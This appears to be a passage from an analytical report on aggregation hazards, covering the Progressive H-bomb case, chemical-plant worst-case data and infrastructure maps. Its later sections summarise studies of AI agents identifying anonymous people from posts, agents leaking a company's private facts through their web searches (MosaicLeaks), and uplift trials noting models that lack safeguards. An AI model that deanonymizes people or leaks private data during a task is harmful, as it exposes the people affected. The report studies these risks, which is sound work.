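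The judge decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could correct that error later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He did not estimate how likely the article was to contribute to a nuclear war, and without that estimate, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything with a conceivable connection to a catastrophe.

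Warren also asked whether the two sides would accept mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. According to a press report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he issued the injunction after his last-minute plea for voluntary censorship failed.

The injunction lasted about six months. A California computer programmer wrote a letter about the hydrogen bomb, and a small newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed it in full. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reported that the Justice Department announced the next day that it was dropping the case. The department also dropped a restraining order against a student newspaper in Berkeley. Quist wrote that the letter contained essentially the same information as the article, so stopping one magazine no longer kept that information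 secret. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The government has never sued anyone else for refusing to keep privately produced Restricted Data secret, and no appeals court ruled on its argument about public information.

The lawsuit over Morland's article may have done some of the damage it was meant to prevent. Without it, a foreign scientist reading the article would have had to judge whether a freelance writer had guessed correctly. Once officials swore that the article contained real secrets, the scientist had good reason to trust it.

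Warren had predicted that faster proliferation would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage". India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea announced one in 2017, but no public evidence connects either programme to the article. This lack of evidence counts more against immediate damage than against the prediction as a whole, because governments rarely disclose what their weapons scientists read.

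### Releases by mistake

While the *Progressive* case was in court, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found thermonuclear weapon reports on the open shelves of a government library in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government said it had declassified the reports by mistake. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, looked into how this had happened.

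Officials declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976 and took many shortcuts to finish sooner, according to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979). An earlier GAO report, summarised in LegiStorm's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), found errors in about 6% of one group of documents that officials rechecked. The same rate across the whole programme would mean about 90,000 mistakes, but the true number could be far lower if officials rechecked that group because it looked especially risky.

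GAO warned that some of the documents could damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but no weapons programme is publicly known to have benefited from documents on the library's shelves. The case fits Quist's view that a harmful compilation often results from an earlier mistake about a single item. A collector can't assume that every public document is safe, and making a large collection searchable helps people find the few dangerous ones. It also helps officials find and correct their mistakes if they search the collection before others do.

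In March 2006, the US government began posting captured Iraqi documents on a public website so that volunteers could help translate and examine them. Some described Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. In November, *The New York Times* reported that weapons experts thought these documents could help a country trying to build a bomb, and the government took the site down. The experts worried mainly about specific technical papers that had not been public before, so this was closer to an ordinary release of sensitive information than to a mosaic of individually harmless pieces. There is no public evidence that any country used the papers, but anyone could have copied them while they were online.

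The 2009 case is more like a collection of capability reports. The Government Printing Office posted a draft declaration that the United States prepared for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. The draft listed hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities, many of them already publicly known. The office removed it in early June, after a newsletter about government secrecy drew attention to it. Officials at the responsible agencies later told congressional investigators that the release did not appear to have damaged national security.

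That assessment came within months, so it couldn't rule out later harm, and it came from agencies that shared responsibility for the mistake. Their conclusion is still plausible for a list of this kind, because someone planning to attack a nuclear site needs only one target and can find a well-known power station without a list. A country that wanted to understand the whole American civilian programme would have gained more from it.

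### Did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The best evidence that secrecy worked comes from 1940, before the US government had imposed any. Physicists in the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, so they agreed to hold back important papers. One withheld paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same kind of measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thought their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

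This is an inference about what German scientists would have done, and Germany was also fighting a war with limited resources. The case is still stronger than most claims about secrecy, because the withheld paper would have corrected a specific mistake. But because the physicists were withholding a new result, their success supports careful review before publication much more than it supports restricting a collection of published results.

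The opposing view is that materials and skilled labour were the real barriers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* concludes this from the Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists without access to secrets produced a workable design. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* argues that secrecy has done little to prevent proliferation and has stifled public debate. Even Warren, who ruled for secrecy, accepted that a country needs a large industry to build a hydrogen bomb.

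American policy moved towards this view in 1954. The 1946 Act had treated helping other countries build reactors as helping them build weapons. Under the 1954 Act, the United States shared reactor technology and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting it to military use. Congress accepted some risk that a country would use an American reactor to make a bomb.

Secrecy also caused problems inside the Manhattan Project. Groves insisted that people learn only what they needed for their own jobs. According to Quist, this rule caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The people who needed the information to prevent an accident were in the same position as defenders who need capability reports to prevent harm.

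Both views can be right about different kinds of information. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and eight years to produce the material, and starts both at the same time. A compilation that cuts the design work to one year doesn't bring the bomb any closer, because the material still takes eight years. A compilation that helps the country choose a better production method, and so cuts production to six years, brings the bomb two years closer. On this reasoning, the Smyth Report's overall picture was potentially more useful to a new nuclear programme than Phillips's design. For terrorists who had stolen the material, the design would be the bottleneck, so Phillips's design could be more useful than the report.

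Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but that doesn't settle the argument. Effective secrecy could explain the small number, but so could scarce material, a shortage of skilled people or politics, since many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Producing them takes large factories that other countries may detect, and governments can guard existing stocks. But a capability report may point to a model that anyone can download, often without paying or attracting attention. Someone who learns that Model M is the most capable free model can download it the same day. Because there is no eight-year wait for material, finding the right model, elicitation method and missing safeguard could make up much more of the total delay.

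How much an attacker needs besides information depends on the field. Someone trying to break into computers may need little more than a capable model, some computing power and a vulnerable target. A biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so the nuclear cases are a better guide to reports about biology than to reports about hacking.

Capability reports also go out of date sooner. A correct description of a hydrogen bomb is as accurate now as it was in 1979, but a ranking of free models becomes outdated whenever a better model appears, even though the models on it work as well as before. Warren's argument that delay is valuable may therefore be stronger for a capability report, because a few months could be enough for a software company to fix the flaws that a model can exploit.

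Defenders also have much more to gain from capability reports than from bomb designs. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy, and a city can't protect itself from the bomb by studying how it works. But if a hospital's security team reads that a free model can exploit a particular flaw, it can install the patch.

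## Chemical plant and infrastructure data that governments restricted

Data about chemical plants resemble capability reports more closely than bomb designs do, because firefighters and neighbours need many of the same facts an attacker would want. In the late 1990s, the US government planned to publish a national database of the worst accidents that could happen at chemical plants. It restricted the database instead, mainly because an attacker would gain more from searching thousands of entries together than from reading a few.

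### The worst-case estimates

After a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed several laws on chemical accidents. One of them required plants with large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to send risk management plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and required public access to those plans. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency chose to rely partly on publicity to make plants safer, instead of ordering specific precautions.

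Each plan estimates what an accident could do outside the plant. For the worst case, the operator assumes that the largest tank or pipe releases its full contents in a light wind. The operator reports how far the dangerous effects could spread, how many people live within that distance, and whether the area includes places such as schools and hospitals, but doesn't estimate how likely the accident is. About 15,000 plants had filed plans by April 2000, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the rule that EPA and the Department of Justice proposed on access to the plans.

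EPA designed an electronic form so it could put the plans online. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for a target without leaving a record. EPA agreed to keep the accident estimates off its website, but officials worried that the Freedom of Information Act would force the agency to hand over the whole database electronically.

Congress responded on August 5, 1999, with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act exempted the estimates from freedom of information requests for at least a year, while the government assessed the risks and benefits of publication and wrote permanent rules. It also banned officials from giving the public EPA's database, the relevant pages of the plans, or any state or national ranking of plants based on them. Officials who wilfully broke the ban could be fined up to $1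 million for a year's violations.

The Act restricted the form of the information more than the facts. An official could tell a public meeting that a gas cloud might reach the local school, but could not hand out the page of the plan that showed this. Plants could publish their own estimates, and about 1,000 told EPA they had done so. EPA listed those plants online but would not pass on their estimates. The Department of Justice and EPA's final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), explains that disclosures by individual plants did not significantly raise the concern behind the law, which was a large, searchable collection of data.

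### The Justice Department's risk assessment

The Justice Department concluded that posting the estimates would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. Nobody had caused a release from an American plant for terrorist purposes, but police had stopped two such plots by domestic groups in the previous two years. The department also cited attacks on plants abroad, including in Bosnia, as evidence that explosives could cause large releases.

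The department also considered marginal risk. Much of the information was already public, and a skilled person could calculate the rest. However, nobody had assembled the most useful estimates in one place, and the summaries that plants had put online varied too much to compare. The department also thought an attacker would trust official figures more than someone's handwritten notes. In the terms used for capability reports, the database offered gathering, completeness and a form of expert selection.

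Critics of the assessment said that the same reasoning would justify hiding baseball schedules and stadium capacities, since an attacker could use them to estimate casualties. The Department of Justice and the EPA replied that a stadium's capacity reveals only how many people are there, while the plant data also covered the area and types of building that a release could affect. They added that a chemical plant can itself become a weapon. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more likely an attack would be if the data were online.

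### EPA's benefit assessment

EPA had better records of the harm that publication might prevent. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants covered by the rule reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. The plants lost more than $1 billion to direct damage and two to four times as much to interrupted business.

To estimate what publicity could achieve, EPA looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' routine emissions. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988, although industrial production had risen by 28%. Regulation and economic incentives also contributed, so EPA compared factories that the press had named as the worst polluters with other factories. The named factories appeared to have cut their emissions significantly more. The difference could partly be because factories with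 exceptionally high emissions have more that they can easily cut, but EPA also found larger reductions at low-emission factories that had received bad press.

The assessment's most useful evidence for a collection of capability reports is about how convenience affects the use of data. Local emergency planning committees held chemical records for about 560,000 sites and would show them to anyone who asked. The roughly 3,200 committees together received around 3,500 requests a year, or about one each. The public was at least 250 times as likely to look at environmental data on Scorecard, a website run by an environmental group, as to request records from a committee. Scorecard also ranked factories and explained the health effects of their emissions. It had more than half a million page views a month, while a site offering the raw emissions data had 240,000 searches a year. Page views and searches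 are different measures, but the figures suggest that sorting and explaining data attracts far more readers than only making it available.

The 1999 Act had already made many state and local officials unwilling to obtain or discuss the estimates. They feared disclosing them by accident, even though the Act punished only wilful disclosure.

### Weighing the two assessments

Neither assessment estimated how many deaths publication would prevent or cause. The agencies said they didn't have the data, and a hypothetical calculation shows how precise their estimates would have had to be. The 33 deaths amount to 6.6 a year, so preventing one in ten would save about two lives every three years. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, raising the annual chance of one by about 1 in 1,500 would cancel out that benefit, and nobody could have measured so small a change.

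The agencies favoured caution for two reasons. An attacker trying to maximise damage would probably do much more harm than a typical accident, and the risk of an attack would begin as soon as the data went online, while plants would take time to respond to public pressure. One critic objected that the government was giving up protection against real accidents because of "greatly exaggerated fears of the unknown".

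### The compromise of 2000

The rule that took effect on August 4, 2000, treated each part of the estimates according to how much the Justice Department thought it would help an attacker.

| Part of the estimate | Value to an attacker, according to the assessment | Public access under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the release, people and buildings affected, maps | Greatest, because it allows someone to compare targets | On paper in reading rooms |
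| Chemical, quantity, speed and cause of the release | Lower but still appreciable | On paper in reading rooms, apart from a few widely known standard values that went online |
| Safety equipment that would limit the release | Lowest, and similar information was already public | Online |

Some people wanted EPA to put at least the chemical's name online. The agencies refused for what they called "mosaic" reasons, because a reader could use some details about a release to calculate how far it would spread. They identified specific items and a specific inference, which is more than many agencies in the freedom of information cases did.

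The rule required at least 50 federal reading rooms across the country. Visitors who showed photo identification could read the estimates for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the United States, and could take notes but not make copies. The agencies chose ten because 82% of the counties with any of these plants had ten or fewer. Plants that might affect the area where a visitor lived or worked didn't count toward the limit. Local agencies could offer similar access to the estimates for local plants and didn't have to check identification.

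EPA also planned an online lookup called the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System. Someone who entered an address would learn whether a release might reach it, but not which plant or chemical was involved. This would warn residents and give them a reason to find out more, but would be little help to an attacker choosing a target.

### Could outsiders rebuild the database?

Several people told the agencies that visitors could copy the estimates by hand and post them online, or that an organisation could send many members and pool their notes. At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to copy the estimates for 15,000 plants, but 125 people could do it in a year. One critic suggested applying the limit to organisations. The agencies replied that they couldn't, because the Act guaranteed access to any member of the public.

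They also decided against a national database of visitors. Staff would check the month's sign-in sheets at their own reading room, and visitors would certify that they hadn't exceeded the limit elsewhere. This protected readers' privacy, but nobody would routinely notice a group collecting data on different plants from different rooms. In *Taylor*, by contrast, the Army could claim that it would notice a series of related requests because it received them all.

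The agencies accepted this weakness because they mainly wanted to prevent anonymous access to large amounts of data. Copying by hand is slow, and the agencies expected criminals to avoid showing identification. The limit therefore works best against someone who wants to compare thousands of plants. Someone who has already chosen a plant and is willing to sign in can read its estimates in one visit.

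Others worried that the address lookup would reveal how far a release could spread. The agencies said it couldn't, because an answer wouldn't show whether an address was near the edge of the danger zone. But they considered only one answer at a time, and several permitted answers together may reveal more than one does, as with the payroll database that disclosed Alice's salary.

### Public access in 2025 and 2026

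The reading rooms and the address lookup still exist. According to EPA, visitors must show photo identification and can see the estimates for no more than ten plants in a calendar month. The agency's recent disputes have been about the parts of the plans that the 1999 Act doesn't restrict, including chemical names and accident histories.

EPA has repeatedly changed its policy on those parts (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, EPA, 2026). In 2017, it required plants to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked. It repealed this requirement in 2019, arguing that consolidating public information might give "a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities of a facility". In 2024, it required plants to answer requests from people who lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles. It also launched the Risk Management Public Data Tool, a website that made most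 of the unrestricted data available and showed the plants on a map.

The website, which covered nearly 12,000 plants, lasted just over a year. EPA took it down on a Friday evening in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists asked for its removal, according to The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the industry groups cited security. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), which wants the website restored, pointed out in a letter to EPA that the site had never included the worst-case estimates.

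By September 2025, the coalition had published its own map of the plants, which it updates about once a week. Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* notes that the map also shows how close the plants are to schools and hospitals. Removing the official website therefore left a group outside the government in control of the most convenient version of the data, with some of the context that had worried the Justice Department in 2000 added. The removal did little to hinder attackers, but residents who had relied on the government's website now had to find and trust another source.

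In February 2026, EPA proposed bringing its website back without the map and limiting searches to a county or a plant's name. The proposal would also end the plants' duty to answer requests, which EPA estimated had cost them $12.8 million a year. The search limit would inconvenience a casual reader more than a determined collector, who could search one county after another. The Heritage Foundation welcomed EPA's reconsideration and argued that the 2024 rule had let transparency "overwhelm security concerns". EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, replied that workers, residents and emergency crews need the information, and that removing the website had undermined public comment on the proposal.

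EPA accepted comments until May 11. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, last updated on July 22, 2026, the website was still offline while the agency evaluated and improved it.

In the same proposal, EPA wrote that it knew of no new data connecting public access to sensitive parts of the plans with crime or deliberate releases. It cited a 2021 study that found 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries but no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but much weaker evidence that publishing the worst-case estimates would be safe, because the government has never put the full set online.

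### What firefighters didn't know in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser warehouse in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion came roughly 20 minutes after the first signs of fire. It killed 15 people, 12 of whom were emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its 2016 final report that the volunteer firefighters had probably not known that the ammonium nitrate could explode. Some knew about the danger from the site's tanks of ammonia. The fire department had not planned or trained for a fire at the warehouse, and the available guidance on fighting fires involving this fertiliser was inadequate.

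The restrictions on worst-case estimates did not cause these deaths. Ammonium nitrate wasn't on EPA's list for risk management plans, so the company's plan covered only ammonia, and no reading room could have provided a warning about ammonium nitrate. The company had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state under a different law. The failure was in getting that information to the fire crew in a way they understood. This supports EPA's finding that people seldom use records they have to request, and suggests that explaining a hazard matters as much as disclosing it.

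Texas responded to public interest in such sites by releasing less information about them. In 2014, the state attorney general's office ruled that officials could withhold chemical inventories under a state antiterrorism law. Attorney General Greg Abbott suggested that residents ask companies what they stored. This left residents to find the information themselves, though they might not know which companies to ask.

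In 2016, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had deliberately set the fire that led to the explosion, although it announced no arrest. If the bureau was right, EPA was wrong to cite research showing that the industries covered by its rules had suffered no intentional events since the 1970s. But there is no public evidence that an arsonist used published data.

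The compromise of 2000 encouraged residents to get information from local committees, which remain an unreliable substitute for public access. In a 2023 survey of 49 states and two territories, 2,554 committees were active, while 1,236 were inactive or their status was unknown.

### A break-in at a closed database

The US government also had a database of chemical plants that was never open to the public. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through which companies reported their most dangerous chemicals, their security weaknesses and their plans for protecting the sites. The tool also held personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism.

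In January 2024, hackers got into the system through a flaw in a remote-access device. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any data and said that the data were encrypted. But it couldn't rule out unauthorised access, so it warned the companies and individuals who might be affected. The programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, but the government still held the data.

Keeping a collection secret doesn't remove the risk of gathering it, and can make a break-in more harmful, because companies give a closed system details they would never publish. A break-in to a collection of published capability reports would do less harm. But if the operators also accept unpublished reports because access is restricted, the collection becomes a more valuable target.

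### RAND's study of public maps and data

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal agencies removed many maps and other geographical data from their websites. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the research organisation RAND examined whether such restrictions made sense.

John Baker and his colleagues at RAND worked out what an attacker would need to know to choose a target and plan an attack. They then searched federal agencies' public sources and identified 629 datasets that might help. For each one, they asked whether it would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere. They also looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government and considered what the public would lose from restrictions.

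Fewer than 6% of the federal datasets (at most 37) seemed useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most six) seemed both useful and unique. The researchers found none that an attacker would need. Attackers generally needed detailed, current information about a site, and they could often get better information by visiting it or reading industry publications.

This is the clearest estimate of marginal risk for any of the restricted data. It implies that removing federal datasets would rarely deprive an attacker of anything important. But the figures depend on experts' judgements about hypothetical attackers, and nobody tested them by asking people to plan an attack with and without the data. They also describe datasets separately, and a low rating for each of 629 datasets doesn't rule out a revealing combination.

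### Sean Gorman's map of fibre-optic networks

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, had already produced such a combination. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2003 that he had used public sources to map American businesses and industries, along with the fibre-optic cables connecting them. He then used mathematics to look for the links whose loss would do the most damage.

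Executives and government officials who saw Gorman's work were alarmed. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, said Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. Gorman later published his general findings without the detailed map.

The cable routes Gorman collected were public, but his analysis showed which ones mattered most, which no single source had shown. Quist would have called this substantive value and judged it as new information. A ranking of the weakest safeguards across all models might add something comparable, but a list of capability reports sorted by date would not.

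The officials' reaction shows they thought the map was dangerous, but not how long an attacker would have needed to make one. In 2015, researchers led by Ramakrishnan Durairajan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a map of the main long-distance cables in the United States. They had spent about four years compiling it from internet providers' maps and public records. They found that at least two providers shared nearly 90% of the conduits, the pipes that carry the cables. A company that buys a backup connection from a second provider may therefore lose both connections when somebody cuts one conduit. Companies need to know which conduits are shared to choose a backup that works, though an attacker could use the same information to decide which conduit to cut.

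## Experiments on how people and AI systems assemble scattered information

The researchers who mapped America's long-distance cables needed about four years to assemble their public sources. The longer such work takes, the more time a ready-made collection could save an attacker. Experiments have measured how well people and AI systems can assemble scattered information themselves, beginning with a secret American test in the 1960s.

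### The Nth Country Experiment (1964–1967)

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. Four countries had already tested one, and the experiment was meant to show how hard it would be for the next, or "Nth", country. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, the physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed a weapon before.

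The design had to be good enough that a few such bombs would strengthen a small country's position abroad. The physicists could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended in April 1967. Weapons experts judged the design credible. James Frank, a veteran designer, told the two men that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

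The experiment is strong evidence that a few skilled people can assemble a dangerous design from public sources. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary people, because all three physicists ranked in the top quarter of those with American doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Nobody built the bomb or made the material for it, which would have required facilities costing about $60 million. The team also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, so their success doesn't show that Morland's article in *The Progressive* was harmless.

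Some of the team's sources may not have been harmless either. Their report has a section on possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature. If those leaks helped the team, the case partly fits Quist's view that a dangerous compilation usually results from an earlier mistake about a single item.

The Department of Energy still withholds the team's bibliography, even though it lists public works. The list is a clear example of expert selection because it would show which of the many publications on physics and explosives had helped someone design a working bomb. The experiment cannot measure the value of a collection, because the laboratory never gave the bibliography to a second team to see how much faster they would finish.

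### A fact that no training document contains

A developer could try to keep a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, from learning a dangerous fact by deleting that fact from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could still work out a missing fact from hints in separate documents.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between "City 50337" and well-known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers slightly altered the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. No single statement contained the answer, and the model couldn't look back at the statements or write out its reasoning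 when answering.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had some success on all five kinds of task the researchers tried, including working out a coin's bias from individual flips. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. There were also far more hints than there would be in capability reports. The model was given about 5,000 statements on each hidden city, whereas reports 3 and 4 in the six-report example have only one matching score. An attacker today would more likely ask an AI agent to find the two reports and compare them, which is a much easier way to make the connection.

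### Identifying people from scattered posts

Matching the unnamed model in report 3 to a named model in report 4 is similar to identifying who wrote anonymous posts. In both cases, someone takes details from an anonymous source and looks for a named source that shares them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems identify people from their anonymous posts.

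The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to guess in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

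People who advertise their LinkedIn profiles are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. A more realistic test used scientist interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves because there was no list of correct answers.

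Another experiment separated the work of finding candidates from the work of comparing them. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set each method to be right in 99% of the matches it proposed:

- A traditional method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1% of the people.
- A search for accounts with similar AI-written summaries found 4.4%.
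- The same search, followed by AI models that reasoned about the best candidates, found 45.1%.

Comparing the candidates therefore made much more difference than listing them. A plain archive of capability reports would mainly help with listing, and readers would still have to notice when two reports describe the same model. AI can now do much of that comparison, with or without an archive.

More overlap also made matching much easier. The researchers split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and tried to match them. With 90% of its matches correct, their method identified 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Each extra detail that two capability reports share should make them easier to match. One shared detail might be enough, though, because an exact test score can be more distinctive than a popular film,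 and there are far fewer AI models than Reddit users.

Lermen and colleagues thought AI was mostly reducing the cost of this work, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. A well-staffed intelligence agency may therefore gain little new ability. The change is larger for people who could never have afforded an investigator.

### MosaicLeaks

An observer can also learn secrets by combining the questions somebody asks. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that answer linked questions using both a company's private files and the public web. A second AI system saw only each agent's web searches and tried to work out what was in the files.

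In one example, an agent searches the web twice for how much traffic grew in 2020 at a supermarket called Lee's Market, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private file. The next question depends on that number, so the agent searches for something else that was 15%. No single search reveals the company's growth rate, but an observer who sees all three can guess it.

The benchmark contains 1,001 of these tasks. The researchers tested several AI models and then trained a small one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. They counted a leak whenever the observer recovered all or part of a private fact.

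| Version of the agent | Tasks solved completely | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for performance alone made the agent search more often, which gave the observer more information. Instructing the original agent to protect private information reduced leaks only slightly, to 25.5%.

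The agent trained to avoid leaks made more web searches than the original, but it removed the details that connected them. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% for the original, and was much less likely to include a percentage. This suggests that publishers of capability reports can sometimes prevent readers from making a dangerous connection with small edits.

The leak rate also depended on the observer. On a set of 100 tasks, the original agent's leak rate was 38.3% with the usual observer and 52.0% with a different AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus also judged whether the guesses were correct, so the higher rate may reflect more lenient grading as well as better guessing.

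The leak rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the observer saw every search in order, with no other users' searches mixed in. The rates also count facts that a single careless search revealed, so they don't measure how much the observer gained from combining searches. Defenders who use a searchable collection could face the same risk. If a hospital's security team looks up several weaknesses of one AI system, anyone who can see those searches may infer that the hospital uses that system.

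### Trials that compare AI with the internet

A person who has assembled the right facts may still be unable to do anything with them. Uplift trials therefore give some people AI and others only ordinary tools, such as search engines, and compare what they achieve. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing trials and criticized many for being too small or having no comparison group. Three larger trials from 2026 had comparison groups but produced different results.

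The largest trial of hands-on laboratory work found little benefit from AI access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out a set of virology procedures. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models. Four of those 77 completed the main sequence of procedures (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

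The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in most procedures. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in writing. The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models may help more.

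AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the trial's headline result that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", but that number is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

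One of the eight problem sets comes closest to testing the effect of gathered information. Everyone working on it, with or without AI, received the main scientific paper they needed. The AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggested that AI's advantage disappeared because participants no longer had to find the right source, only to understand it. If so, a good collection could replace some of AI's help and would be most useful to people without AI. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the AI models sometimes refused to help.

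In Amazon's trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either a search engine or an unreleased AI model. Some participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and used the model to improve it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

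The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for improved ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would have happened.

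Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, but the model still didn't provide material uplift in that field. A report that an AI system gives expert-level answers therefore doesn't establish that it helps people more than a search engine would.

### What the trials imply for a collection

None of these trials tested a collection of capability reports, which would help an attacker less directly. An attacker could learn from the reports which AI model to use, how to get more out of it and which safeguards it lacks, but not virology itself. The trials give some idea of how useful each of these facts might be.

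An attacker who learns which model is best gains only the difference between that model and the one they would otherwise have used. Suppose the best free model raises a novice's accuracy from 5% to 17%, and the second-best raises it to 15%. An attacker who would have used the second-best model gains two percentage points by learning the ranking, out of the twelve that the best model adds over using no AI.

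Better elicitation could help more. On one molecular biology test in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 25%, about half the 49% that the best AI model scored alone. But the novices could have closed much of that gap by trusting the model's answers more, which doesn't require reading any report. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check.

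Information about missing safeguards may have been the least useful to attackers. About 90% of the AI users in Zhang's trial gave no sign that safeguards had made their work difficult. An attacker has little reason to look for the model with the weakest safeguards if most models will help anyway. This information becomes more useful as developers improve safeguards.

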